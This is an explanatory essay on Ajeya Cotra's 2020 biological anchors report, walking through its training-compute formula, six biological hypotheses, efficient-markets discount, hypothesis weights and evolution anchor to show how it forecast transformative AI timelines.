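# How the biological anchors model put a probability on 2020 AI methods being enough

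## What the biological anchors model calculates

The biological anchors model forecasts when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the industrial revolution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, then projected when someone would be able to pay for it. Nobody had trained such a system, so she based her estimate on reference points from biology, called "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

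Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder whose grants include work on the risks of advanced AI. The report grew out of discussions with two of its technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but Cotra warned readers not to take it as the view of either man or of Open Philanthropy. She released it as a draft in four Google documents and asked people not to share its charts on social media.

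Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive because the answer would affect how it spent its money. Karnofsky's (2016) *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had set out the idea of transformative AI, and that year he put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said her work was loosely focused on pinning down the case for that figure. If transformative AI could plausibly come in ten to twenty years, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could bet on particular institutions and technical designs. If she had found no plausible way for it to arrive in the next thirty years, slower investments such as work with high-school students would have looked better.

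For the forecast, Cotra defined transformative AI more concretely, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy doubles roughly every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half. This definition doesn't specify the software, so for the calculation she narrowed it to one trained model that would cause the acceleration if many copies were put to work across the economy. She described it to Filan as a virtual worker who could do what a human employee can do remotely, about as well and as cheaply. She thought such a model would be sufficient for transformative AI, though not quite necessary.

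In the 1990s, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others reasoned that human-level AI would come once a computer as powerful as the brain was cheap, which tended to put it between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that someone could own such a computer and still not know what program to run on it. Her report also counts the cost of finding that program, which in machine learning is the cost of training.

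### What is needed, and what someone can afford

The first half of the model estimates the least computation needed to train transformative AI with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. This quantity, the 2020 compute requirement, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step.

Cotra's definition of "2020 methods" includes methods that researchers could develop with roughly two to five years of design effort, starting from what the field knew in 2020. A new architecture or a new technique for adjusting a network's parameters would count if they could work it out in that time, but an advance that would take the field decades would not. Cotra also assumed that researchers had the data and simulated environments they needed.

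The second half of the model estimates when developers could afford the required computation, based on three trends. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year. Hardware also gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report in 2022, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after a millionfold improvement. Finally, developers spend more. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP, a limit she set with megaprojects like the Manhattan Project in mind.

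The projection starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run, which buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Ignoring any levelling-off, fifteen years of growth at the rates above multiplies this amount by more than 11,000, to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP in 2040.

To get a probability for a given year, Cotra compared the amount of computation that would be affordable that year with the amount required. The affordable amount is a single number, while the requirement is a probability distribution, so the probability is the share of that distribution at or below the affordable amount. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the requirement, which Cotra told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

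### The training formula

Two of the six hypotheses take a total amount of computation straight from biology. For the other four, Cotra used a formula:

**Training computation = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is about three or four words of reading. Cotra's central value is 10^16. She started from a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations per second. That estimate is based on 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second, with each firing equivalent to one to ten operations. Cotra raised the figure by about two orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's (she compared cameras with eyes). She then lowered it by one because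 a transformative model need not match everything a brain does, leaving a net increase of a factor of ten.

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, and Cotra judged that 0.1 to 10 runs per second would match human speed. A model performing 10^16 operations per second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

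K × P^α is the number of pieces of useful feedback the model must receive in training. K and α come from scaling laws, which are empirical relationships between a network's size and the amount of data it needs. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the feedback. Each piece also takes ten times as much computation to process, because F grows in proportion to P, so the total training computation rises about sixtyfold.

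H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. Cotra gave Filan several examples. A language model gets feedback on each word as soon as it predicts it. A model playing StarCraft, a strategy video game, may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. A student can work on a hard mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer at the back of the book. In natural selection, the feedback is whether an animal reproduced, and that can take years.

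Cotra worked through one small case in full, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She took H as one hour (3,600 seconds), F as 10^11, K as 1,700 and P as at least 3 billion, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse in size. The product is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. (Her printed calculation uses 10^11 for P, but 3 billion gives her result.) She found it unsurprising that nobody had done it at that cost.

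With the same K, and with F and P at the scale of a transformative model, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 pieces of feedback, or roughly two per parameter. If each piece takes one second of experience, training requires about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. If each takes a thousand seconds, training requires about 6.5 × 10^33 FLOP, because the model has to run a thousand times longer for every piece. These hand calculations give higher results than Cotra's own figures, by a factor of about twenty at a horizon of 32 seconds. She combined probability distributions for the inputs, while these calculations use single values, including the K of 1,700 from the video-game example.

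### Why the horizon is so uncertain

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machine-learning systems learn. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to find one, a process known as meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have produced the human learning procedure over many generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes about a generation to tell which of two similar learners is better, the horizon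 is also months or years.

The horizon could turn out shorter in several ways. Human overseers can reward a step before its benefits appear, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A long decision can be a chain of short reasoning steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on tasks lasting minutes may carry over to tasks lasting days. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts around twenty. It did so largely because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

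A transformative task would probably mix skills of many horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed fraction of the training data goes to the shortest-horizon behaviour, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on from one second up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra had no strong evidence for either figure, and she reported that much of the disagreement among the people she consulted came from differing intuitions on this question.

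### The six hypotheses

Cotra divided the range of horizons into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand, and treated each band as a separate hypothesis. Within a band, every tenfold step is equally likely. The other three hypotheses rest on different biological quantities.

| Hypothesis | What it is anchored to | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 10^27 to 10^28 |
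| Short-horizon neural network | Brain's operations per second; horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | Brain's operations per second; as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain's operations per second; horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain's operations per second; horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 |
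| Evolution | Computation by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

For comparison, the most expensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP. The lifetime median is at least 10^4 times that, and the evolution median is 10^18 times that.

The lifetime hypothesis starts from 10^15 operations per second over a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Machine-learning systems already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, so Cotra raised the median by a factor of a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, to 10^27. The median rises to 10^28 after she gives less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already have bought, because somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if so little were enough.

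The genome hypothesis still assumes that running the AI takes about as much compute as the brain uses, but it cuts the parameters to about 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might do the same. Feedback is slow, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but training requires comparatively little of it.

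The typical horizon grows a thousandfold with each neural-network band, from 32 seconds to about 9 hours to about a year. The medians in the table grow by a factor of around three thousand at each step. These medians are rounded figures from a draft, and Epoch AI's guide lists 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, so they can't be relied on to within an order of magnitude.

### The forecast

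Cotra combined the hypotheses by weighting each by the probability that the requirement follows the distribution it predicts, and reserved 10% for a requirement larger than any of them predicts. According to Epoch AI's table, comparing the result with the affordability projection gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, gives the chances as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

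Strictly, these are dates by which the computation for one very large training run becomes affordable. Cotra used them as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI and explained to Filan how the two dates could differ. Specialised systems might together transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it, or the computation might become affordable before the necessary data and training environments existed. She expected the model's near-term dates to be too early, because unforeseen bottlenecks matter most in the near term, and its far-term dates to be too late, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

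In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander calls the 2050s date no longer plausible. He attributes most of the error to the affordability half of the model, where Cotra badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

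## How the report assigned its weights

The median requirement ranges from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP across the six hypotheses, so the forecast depends heavily on how much probability each hypothesis gets. Cotra chose these weights at the end of Part 3 of the four-document report. Before doing so, she lowered the probability of requirements so small that companies could already have paid for them.

### The cut at the low end

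Some hypotheses, especially the lifetime hypothesis, implied a real chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's, or a little larger, would have been enough. That run used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra thought AI companies would have spent far more than that on a system they expected to be very profitable, yet none had built one. She called this an "efficient markets" argument and applied it to all six distributions. She assigned zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, applied a discount between 10^23 and 10^27 that weakens with each factor of ten, and applied no discount above 10^27.

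If the discount weakens in equal steps, a requirement of 10^24 FLOP keeps a quarter of its original probability, 10^25 keeps half and 10^26 keeps three quarters. Cotra then rescaled each distribution so that its probabilities added up to one again. She described the same discount to Filan in dollars, saying that she had trouble believing $1 million would be enough and yet nobody had done it, but that at $30 billion she was indifferent. At her optimistic 2020 price, $30 billion buys 3 × 10^27 FLOP, close to where the discount ends.

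The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. The other four each lost less than 5%. A hypothesis that loses probability this way should also lose credibility, because it put that probability on outcomes that the evidence counts against. The standard correction is to multiply each hypothesis's weight by the share of its distribution that remains, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and only one loses 30%, the odds go from 50:50 to 35:50, and the one that lost 30% ends up with a weight of 41%.

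Cotra made this correction by judgment when she chose the final weights. She described it as almost a factor of two against the lifetime hypothesis, although losing 30% is a factor of only about 1.4. Her final weights, which gave the hypothesis 5%, imply that it started at about 7% with the smaller factor or 9% with the larger one. Either way, most of the reason for its low weight must be something other than this correction.

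A broader version of the same argument also counts against the lifetime hypothesis. If the hypothesis were right, investors in 2020 were pricing AI companies far too low. The value that machine learning adds to the economy would also have to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, taking economic growth from about 3% to 30% without passing through the rates in between. Cotra thought AI would already have been earning much more if transformative AI were that close, though she didn't think that markets are always efficient or that progress is always smooth.

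People who expected transformative AI within about five years told her that she trusted markets too much and was ruling out their view in advance. She partly agreed when she spoke to Filan, but said she hadn't ruled their view out absolutely. Filan raised the possibility that a company might hold back because it thought the training run was dangerous, but she doubted that the relevant companies were so altruistic. She guessed that her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, if she had put minimal faith in efficient markets and expected sudden progress.

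The cut also fits poorly with what Cotra was estimating. The 2020 compute requirement allows for two to five years of further design work and assumes that the necessary data and training environments are available. A company in 2020 could have had enough computation but lacked the design or the data, and it would also have needed to believe that the run would work before paying for it. So the absence of a transformative model is weaker evidence about the requirement than it first appears. The fading discount accounts for some of this, but nobody had measured how fast it should fade.

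### Working down from the top

Cotra first estimated the chance that a given hypothesis or any requiring less compute would work, rather than judging each hypothesis separately. She put this chance at 90% for the evolution hypothesis, which requires the most compute of the six, leaving the 10% residual. She put it at 80% for the long-horizon hypothesis. She then chose weights for the four hypotheses requiring the least compute and calculated the weights for long horizon and evolution by subtraction.

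| Hypothesis | Weight | Running total | Where the weight comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | Judgment |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 25% | Judgment |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | Judgment |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 65% | Judgment |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 80% | Remainder: 80 − 35 − 30 |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | Remainder: 90 − 80 |
| Residual | 10% | 100% | Judgment, and the source of the 90% total |

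Some summaries swap the weights for the short and long horizons. Epoch AI, for example, lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. The mistake is easy to miss because the neural-network hypotheses still add up to 65%. Part 3 gives 20% for the short horizon and says the three hypotheses that require the least compute total 35%, which is correct only with the 20% figure.

The 80% total depends on the long-horizon hypothesis, which Cotra called the "naive default". It assumes that an ordinary network of roughly brain scale is used, that the need for data follows existing trends, and that nobody finds a shortcut to long-horizon skills. Cotra considered these assumptions standard or somewhat pessimistic, so she asked what would have to go wrong for the estimate to be too low.

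One possibility was that stochastic gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, might keep getting stuck on poor solutions before it reached a transformative one. The model's estimates could also be wrong, for instance if the network had to be many orders of magnitude larger than a brain or needed far more than ten pieces of feedback per parameter.

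Cotra saw no strong reason to expect either problem. Gradient descent had already produced many useful abilities, including language modelling, which a lot of transformative work would need. The models of 2020 were poor at picking up new skills quickly, but they might simply have been too small. She estimated that even training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a human would cost $200 million. Her framework also implied that the 2020 models should be much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, which she didn't find obviously wrong.

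The argument is mostly that nothing known in 2020 ruled out the default. The comparison with bees is a loose test, since there is no agreed way to rank a language model against an insect. Cotra could see how someone might put the 80% figure closer to a third, though not much lower. That person would also have to change other weights in her table, because the four hypotheses that need the least compute already add up to 65%.

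### Why each hypothesis got its share

Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis 5%. Besides the market argument, she pointed to how much experience machine-learning systems use. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of StarCraft, and OpenAI's Dota system trained on about 200 lifetimes of the game. She thought the hypothesis could still be true if researchers designed a large model that learns as efficiently as a baby, perhaps by building in some of what babies seem to know from birth about objects and language. But she knew of no plausible way to do that within a few years.

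Alternatively, a much smaller model might be enough, running on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second with a horizon of one to ten seconds, but its architecture would have to be far more efficient than the brain's. With the K of 1,700 from her video-game example, the training formula gives about 10^23 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for such a run, which is almost entirely within the range she had already discounted.

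Some people told her that a well-designed curriculum could help a model master the basics early and then learn more efficiently by itself. She told Filan that she didn't find this convincing but gave their judgment some weight.

Cotra gave the short-horizon hypothesis 20%, largely because of the ways she had already described to shorten a horizon, such as rewarding intermediate steps. Several researchers also told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training. A model that had learned this well could then pick up other skills with little extra training.

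Cotra was confident that short-horizon models would be useful. She thought they could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, and gave examples such as customer service, routine coding and fiddly factory jobs. But to make the economy grow ten times faster, a model would have to take over a wide range of jobs or greatly speed up research on some other transformative technology. In both cases it would keep encountering problems that its training hadn't covered, so it would need to learn efficiently, which suggests a longer horizon.

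Cotra gave the genome hypothesis 10% and considered two readings of it. Read literally, it requires researchers to design a network whose roughly 750 million parameters each account for millions of operations every time it runs, far more than in an ordinary network. If this were easy, researchers would probably have done it already to save on training. There was also little evidence that gradient descent could find good solutions in such a network.

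She was more sympathetic to a looser reading, in which the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training must be long-horizon. To test both readings, she returned to the video-game learner. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so on this hypothesis the learner would need roughly 750 million hour-long pieces of feedback. At 10^11 operations per second, that is 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or $2.7 million at her price (she wrote $2.25 million). Researchers had been trying to build models that learn new skills, and she would have expected one to succeed at that cost. This counts against the hypothesis, but only if the 10^11 figure for the learner is about right.

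Cotra gave the medium-horizon hypothesis the most weight, at 30%. If learning to learn naturally has a horizon of several months, the available shortcuts would need to cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to reach hours or days, and by a factor of 100,000 to a million to reach the short-horizon range. She also thought a model could do much more important work with a horizon of hours or days than with one of seconds or minutes. For instance, part of a venture capitalist's job is evaluating one new company after another, and each decision is fairly self-contained. Law, medicine and consulting include similar work.

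A mixture of horizons can also average out to the medium range. When Cotra began the project, she leaned towards thinking that some fixed share of training, perhaps 1% or 10%, would have to go to skills with very long horizons. If 1% of the feedback takes a year of experience and the rest takes almost none, the average is a little under four days, in the medium range. At 10%, the average is about five weeks, in the long range. By the time she finished, she was very uncertain whether this view was right, so it gives only modest support to putting medium first.

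Cotra gave the long-horizon hypothesis the remaining 15%, half the weight of the medium-horizon hypothesis. She called the long horizon the "default" because it was the estimate she would get without assuming any clever improvements, but she thought some improvement was more likely than none. She gave no separate argument for 15%. Because the figure is a remainder, raising the short horizon from 20% to 30% and keeping her other judgments would reduce the long horizon to 5%.

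### Combining the distributions

With the weights chosen, Cotra combined the distributions into a weighted mixture:

**p(C) = w₁p₁(C) + w₂p₂(C) + … + w₇p₇(C)**

C is the compute requirement, each p is one hypothesis's distribution and each w is that hypothesis's weight. Drawing a requirement from the combined distribution is the same as picking a hypothesis with probability equal to its weight, then drawing from that hypothesis's distribution. For example, 10^31 FLOP is the median of the short-horizon distribution, so that hypothesis contributes half of its 20% weight, or 10 percentage points, to the probability that 10^31 FLOP would be enough. The lifetime median is lower, so that hypothesis contributes at least half of its 5% weight. The total is therefore at least 12.5%, plus whatever the other hypotheses contribute.

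The seventh distribution represents the residual, the case where the requirement exceeds every hypothesis. Cotra had no way to estimate how large the requirement would be in that case, so she drew an arbitrary curve to make the chart add up to one. The curve's position doesn't affect the dates, because she assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century.

The result is so wide because a mixture averages the hypotheses' distributions and so preserves their disagreement. Multiplying the distributions together would give a much narrower answer, and its peak can fall at a value that none of the hypotheses favoured. Multiplication is the right method when several instruments independently measure the same thing, but Cotra's hypotheses are rival accounts of how training might work. If the lifetime account is right, the evolution figure shouldn't pull the answer upwards. Averaging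 suits this better, although it doesn't explain why the accounts disagree.

The hypotheses are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Cotra counted one as correct if the computation used fell squarely within its range, even if the training looked nothing like her description. The genome and medium-horizon medians are a factor of ten apart, so a successful run of 10^34 FLOP would fit either one. Moving ten percentage points of weight between these two would change the forecast very little, but moving the same amount from medium-horizon to lifetime would change the forecast for the next decade a great deal.

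### How much was intuition

Cotra told Filan that assigning weights was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise. In Part 3, she similarly warns that the split between hypotheses depends on intuitions that differ from person to person. Most of the criticism she received was about the weights, and she thought that was appropriate. When she released the report in a 2020 post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she also cautioned that her figures were still changing and that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs.

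The weights rest partly on measured facts, such as what AlphaStar's training used and how much experience existing systems needed. These facts are good reasons to give the lifetime hypothesis less weight than the neural-network hypotheses, but they don't settle whether it should get 5% or 10%. There was much less evidence for choosing between short, medium and long horizons, even though those three hypotheses hold 65% of the probability. Nobody had directly studied how horizon length affects the compute needed for training, and Cotra said that studying it was the most valuable thing scaling-law researchers could do for her forecast.

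Cotra checked how much her choice of weights affected the results. Giving all six hypotheses equal weight produced a similar median date, and so did using only the three neural-network hypotheses, weighted equally. But when Filan asked about the near term, she acknowledged that equal weights gave quite different probabilities for the next five and ten years. Equal weighting raises the lifetime hypothesis from 5% to about 17%. The check therefore supports the median more than the early dates, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

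Filan pointed out that the choice between the lifetime and evolution hypotheses resembles an old debate in psychology over how much of the mind is innate. Cotra deliberately left that literature out because she expected it to be a mess and was nervous about making large changes based on it. She also doubted that it would settle the matter. People might learn nearly all their specific behaviour and still depend on a learning method that evolution took a very long time to find. The mind would then look like a blank slate, but copying a childhood's worth of computation still wouldn't be enough.

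When Filan asked Cotra what could change her weights within five years, she suggested training a model on a puzzle game that takes a good player about an hour, gives no score until the end, and has enough levels to train on. If training took about as much compute as an hour-long horizon implied, that would support her way of extrapolating. If it took much less, she would put far more weight on the short-horizon hypothesis.

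## The evolution hypothesis and the leftover 10 percent

Cotra's 10% weight on the evolution hypothesis and the 10% residual both allow for the possibility that 2020 methods would fall well short of the long-horizon default.

The evolution hypothesis starts from the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence. If researchers' architectures and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, then training a transformative model should take about as much computation as animal nervous systems performed while human intelligence evolved. Like the long-horizon and genome hypotheses, this one assumes that the model needs some ability evolution selected for, such as learning new skills from little experience, but it assumes far less help from human design. Training would take about as much computation as simulating natural selection from a very primitive start, such as a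 few dozen randomly connected nerve cells.

### Adding up evolution's computation

The estimate is a product of three rough figures:

**10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP**

To estimate how long nervous systems have been evolving, Cotra reasoned that nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from other complex-celled life. TimeTree, an online database of such splits, gave a date of about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

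For the other two figures, she took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any moment. The laboratory species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 operations per second. At that rate, 10^21 worms would perform 10^25 operations per second.

Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 operations per second each, together perform 7 × 10^24 per second, or 70% of the nematodes' figure. But the human population was tiny for almost all of evolutionary history, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. A century of computation by today's human population comes to about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, roughly one part in five million of 10^41. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, treats every animal except the nematode as a rounding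 error. On Cotra's numbers, that is a fair description of humans over the whole period, though not today.

Cotra's inputs were not consistent. A few lines after giving the figure of 600 million years, she wrote about a billion, and in the interview with Filan she said 1.2 billion. When she later compared evolution with AlphaStar, she used 3 × 10^24 operations per second instead of 10^25. The lowest combination of these figures gives about 6 × 10^40 FLOP and the highest about 4 × 10^41. This difference of less than a factor of ten hardly matters, because the nematode count alone is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

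Later accounts of the calculation vary too. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) uses a billion years but still writes it as 10^16 seconds. Astral Codex Ten uses 10^20 animals at 10^5 operations each, which gives the same product. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mistakenly gives 10^45, which is ten thousand times too high.

Nearly all the animals in Cotra's total left no human descendants, although she called the nematode-sized creature an "average ancestor". Epoch AI illustrates the breadth of the total with a tree of life on which the evolution hypothesis covers every branch that has neurons, while the single lifetime behind the lifetime hypothesis is too small to see. Using the total also requires assuming that operations in nervous systems are the right measure of what it took to produce human intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt list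 this among the approach's assumptions, along with the assumption that a transformative system would take no more computation to develop than a human-level one.

### A wide distribution with a long lower tail

To turn the calculation into a probability distribution, Cotra first combined her uncertainty about the length of time, the number of animals and the computation in a nematode's nervous system with the uncertainty she had used elsewhere about how human designs compare with nature's. She then multiplied the result by a random factor with a median of one, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. Because the factor's median is one, the distribution's median stays at 10^41.

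This extra factor reflects the view that researchers should expect to need less computation than evolution used. With the full amount, they would have about an even chance of success or better, and there is a substantial chance that much less would be enough, with the probability falling slowly at smaller amounts. The lifetime distribution has an extra factor of the same width, but its long tail is on the high side because researchers should expect to need more computation than a lifetime uses.

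With a spread this wide, the evolution hypothesis overlaps considerably with its neighbours. If the extra factor were symmetrical and nothing else were uncertain, about 27% of the distribution would lie below 10^38 FLOP, the median for the long horizon, and about 8% below 10^34.

"Larger than the evolution hypothesis" means larger than its whole distribution, half of which already lies above 10^41 FLOP. So the chance that 10^41 FLOP would fall short is at least 15%, which is the 10% residual plus half of the evolution hypothesis's 10%.

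### Why Cotra didn't move the estimate down

For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra had set the median a thousand times higher than the biological figure, partly because human artefacts tend to cost more to make than their natural counterparts. She saw a case for setting the evolution median below the biological figure, since researchers could use smaller populations than nature did or give clearer signals about which candidates were doing well, but she left it at 10^41.

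One reason was simplicity, since she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She also thought she might have undercounted. Her sum leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and properly simulating the DNA of an early animal with only a handful of neurons might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. Estimating these omissions would have taken a while, so she used what she called "an easy fudge" and let them offset the savings that researchers could make.

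She also thought it would be odd for the long-horizon hypothesis to require more computation than the evolution hypothesis, which is meant for people who expect researchers' methods to do worse than stochastic gradient descent. The long-horizon median is only three orders of magnitude below evolution's, so a larger upward shift would have had that result. Finally, she expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that training would take substantially more computation than evolution did. She disagreed but wanted to give their view some weight in the distribution.

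None of this is evidence that the savings and the omissions are similar in size. If populations could have been a thousand times smaller with no loss, that alone would bring 10^41 down to 10^38. The worry about the order of the hypotheses is about what the category is for. The median is best read as standing for "about as much as nature used", and the long lower tail reflects Cotra's belief that researchers could do better.

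### What the evolution weight covers

The evolution hypothesis got its 10% by subtraction, so its meaning depends on why the requirement might exceed the long-horizon estimate. Training might keep getting stuck on poor solutions, the quantities in the model might be too small, or both.

If poor solutions vastly outnumbered transformative ones, a longer run would mostly find more poor solutions. Cotra's version of this worry covers gradient descent and any other search method that researchers could design in a few years.

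Errors in these quantities can greatly change the estimate of training computation. If the brain is a hundred times more powerful than Carlsmith's central estimate, the model needs a hundred times the operations per second and a hundred times the parameters. The training formula has feedback growing as the 0.8 power of the parameters, so training computation rises about 4,000-fold, and the long-horizon median goes from 10^38 to 4 × 10^41 FLOP. If the brain estimate were right but training needed a thousand times more feedback than the trend predicts, the median would be 10^41 FLOP.

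Cotra's sketches of a possible 10^41 FLOP training run mostly assume that the methods work and the quantities are larger. One is a very large model that performs about 10^18 operations per subjective second, has a similar number of parameters, and is trained on as much data as existing trends predict. With the K of 1,700 from her video-game example, training it would take 10^41 FLOP at a horizon of just under three days. Another is a smaller model trained on much more data. At her central model size and a horizon of one year, it would need about 500 times as much feedback as the formula predicts, or around a thousand pieces per parameter. She also imagined a model that grows during training, as animal brains grew over evolutionary history.

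Only some of these runs resemble evolution. A very large but otherwise ordinary neural network would count as a success for the evolution hypothesis if its training compute fell within the distribution. So would a simulation of competing generations of digital animals that succeeded where gradient descent had failed. In the first case, the methods of 2020 would have worked and the estimates would have been wrong. In the second, gradient descent would have been inadequate and a cruder search would have succeeded instead. The evolution weight covers both cases, and Cotra didn't say how much of the 10% belongs to each.

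The same two explanations apply to the residual. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than estimated and training also needed a thousand times more feedback, the long-horizon median would rise to about 4 × 10^44 FLOP, which could easily fall outside the evolution distribution. If no available search method could find a transformative model at any practical scale, the requirement would be so large that a numerical estimate would mean little. A case belongs to the evolution weight or the residual according to how much computation it requires, whatever the reason. How one classifies these cases partly determines whether the 80% or the 90% total better represents the chance that 2020 methods suffice.

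### Why the residual is 10%

The leftover 10% is Cotra's probability that no hypothesis would work in any form, even if researchers had all the data and training environments they needed. It therefore excludes a real obstacle that makes many people doubt transformative AI, which is that nobody may be able to build a rich enough simulated world. Cotra gave three arguments for keeping the number low.

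The first compares what machine learning had achieved with how much computation evolution used. Animals were under strong pressure to recognise objects and control their movements, and by 2020 artificial systems had made substantial progress on both with vastly less computation. Training AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP, equal to about a thirtieth of a second of evolution's computation at 3 × 10^24 operations per second, and AlphaStar played StarCraft at a professional level. If machine learning had needed as much computation as evolution to reach a given level of ability, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which biologists believe were tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

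This is good evidence that training is far more efficient than natural selection at some things, but it is weaker evidence about learning unfamiliar skills quickly, the ability that matters most in Cotra's own account. AlphaStar learned only one game, and it needed far more practice than a person does. Nobody in 2020 had trained a model to learn a complex new game in a few hours, so nobody could compare the compute needed for that ability with the compute evolution used to produce it. Someone who thinks perception and motor control are the easy part can accept the whole comparison and still favour a large leftover probability.

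Cotra had elsewhere matched AlphaStar with a honeybee, reasoning that the two have similar computing power and seem about equally impressive. Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten what they were supposed to be equally impressive at: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" The argument for a low residual can hold despite this vagueness because it requires only a very rough ranking. AlphaStar has to be clearly more capable than an early jellyfish, but whether it matches a bee matters little.

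Cotra's second argument is that natural selection was very wasteful. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, not on how many are useful for developing intelligence. Natural selection also gives noisy feedback. A clever animal can die in a flood while a dull one has many offspring, so it may take many lives to show that a small improvement in the brain is worth having. Researchers could instead test directly for the behaviour they wanted.

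Both points suggest that a deliberate effort could use less computation than evolution did, but neither comes with an estimate of how much less. A rerun of evolution would also need computation to simulate the animals' surroundings, and the 10^41 figure covers only their nervous systems. Ahuja and Schmidt collected objections that push the estimate in both directions, so evolution's computation should be treated as an upper limit only with caution.

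The third argument concerns the experts who doubted that machine learning would lead to transformative AI. A training run at evolution's scale would use about 10^18 times as much computation as AlphaStar. Cotra noted that this leaves room for a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, trained on much more data than existing trends would require. She thought most experts were usually not considering a run that large when they said current methods would fall short. A researcher can be very pessimistic about machine learning at any scale a company could afford without having a settled view about 10^41 FLOP. She saw little reason to think even specialists could be confident such a run would fail.

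This limits how much their pessimism should raise the residual. But the same lack of experience makes it hard to be confident that the run would succeed. Someone who knew nothing about runs this large would have no grounds for either 10% or 90%, so most of the support for the low figure has to come from the comparison with evolution.

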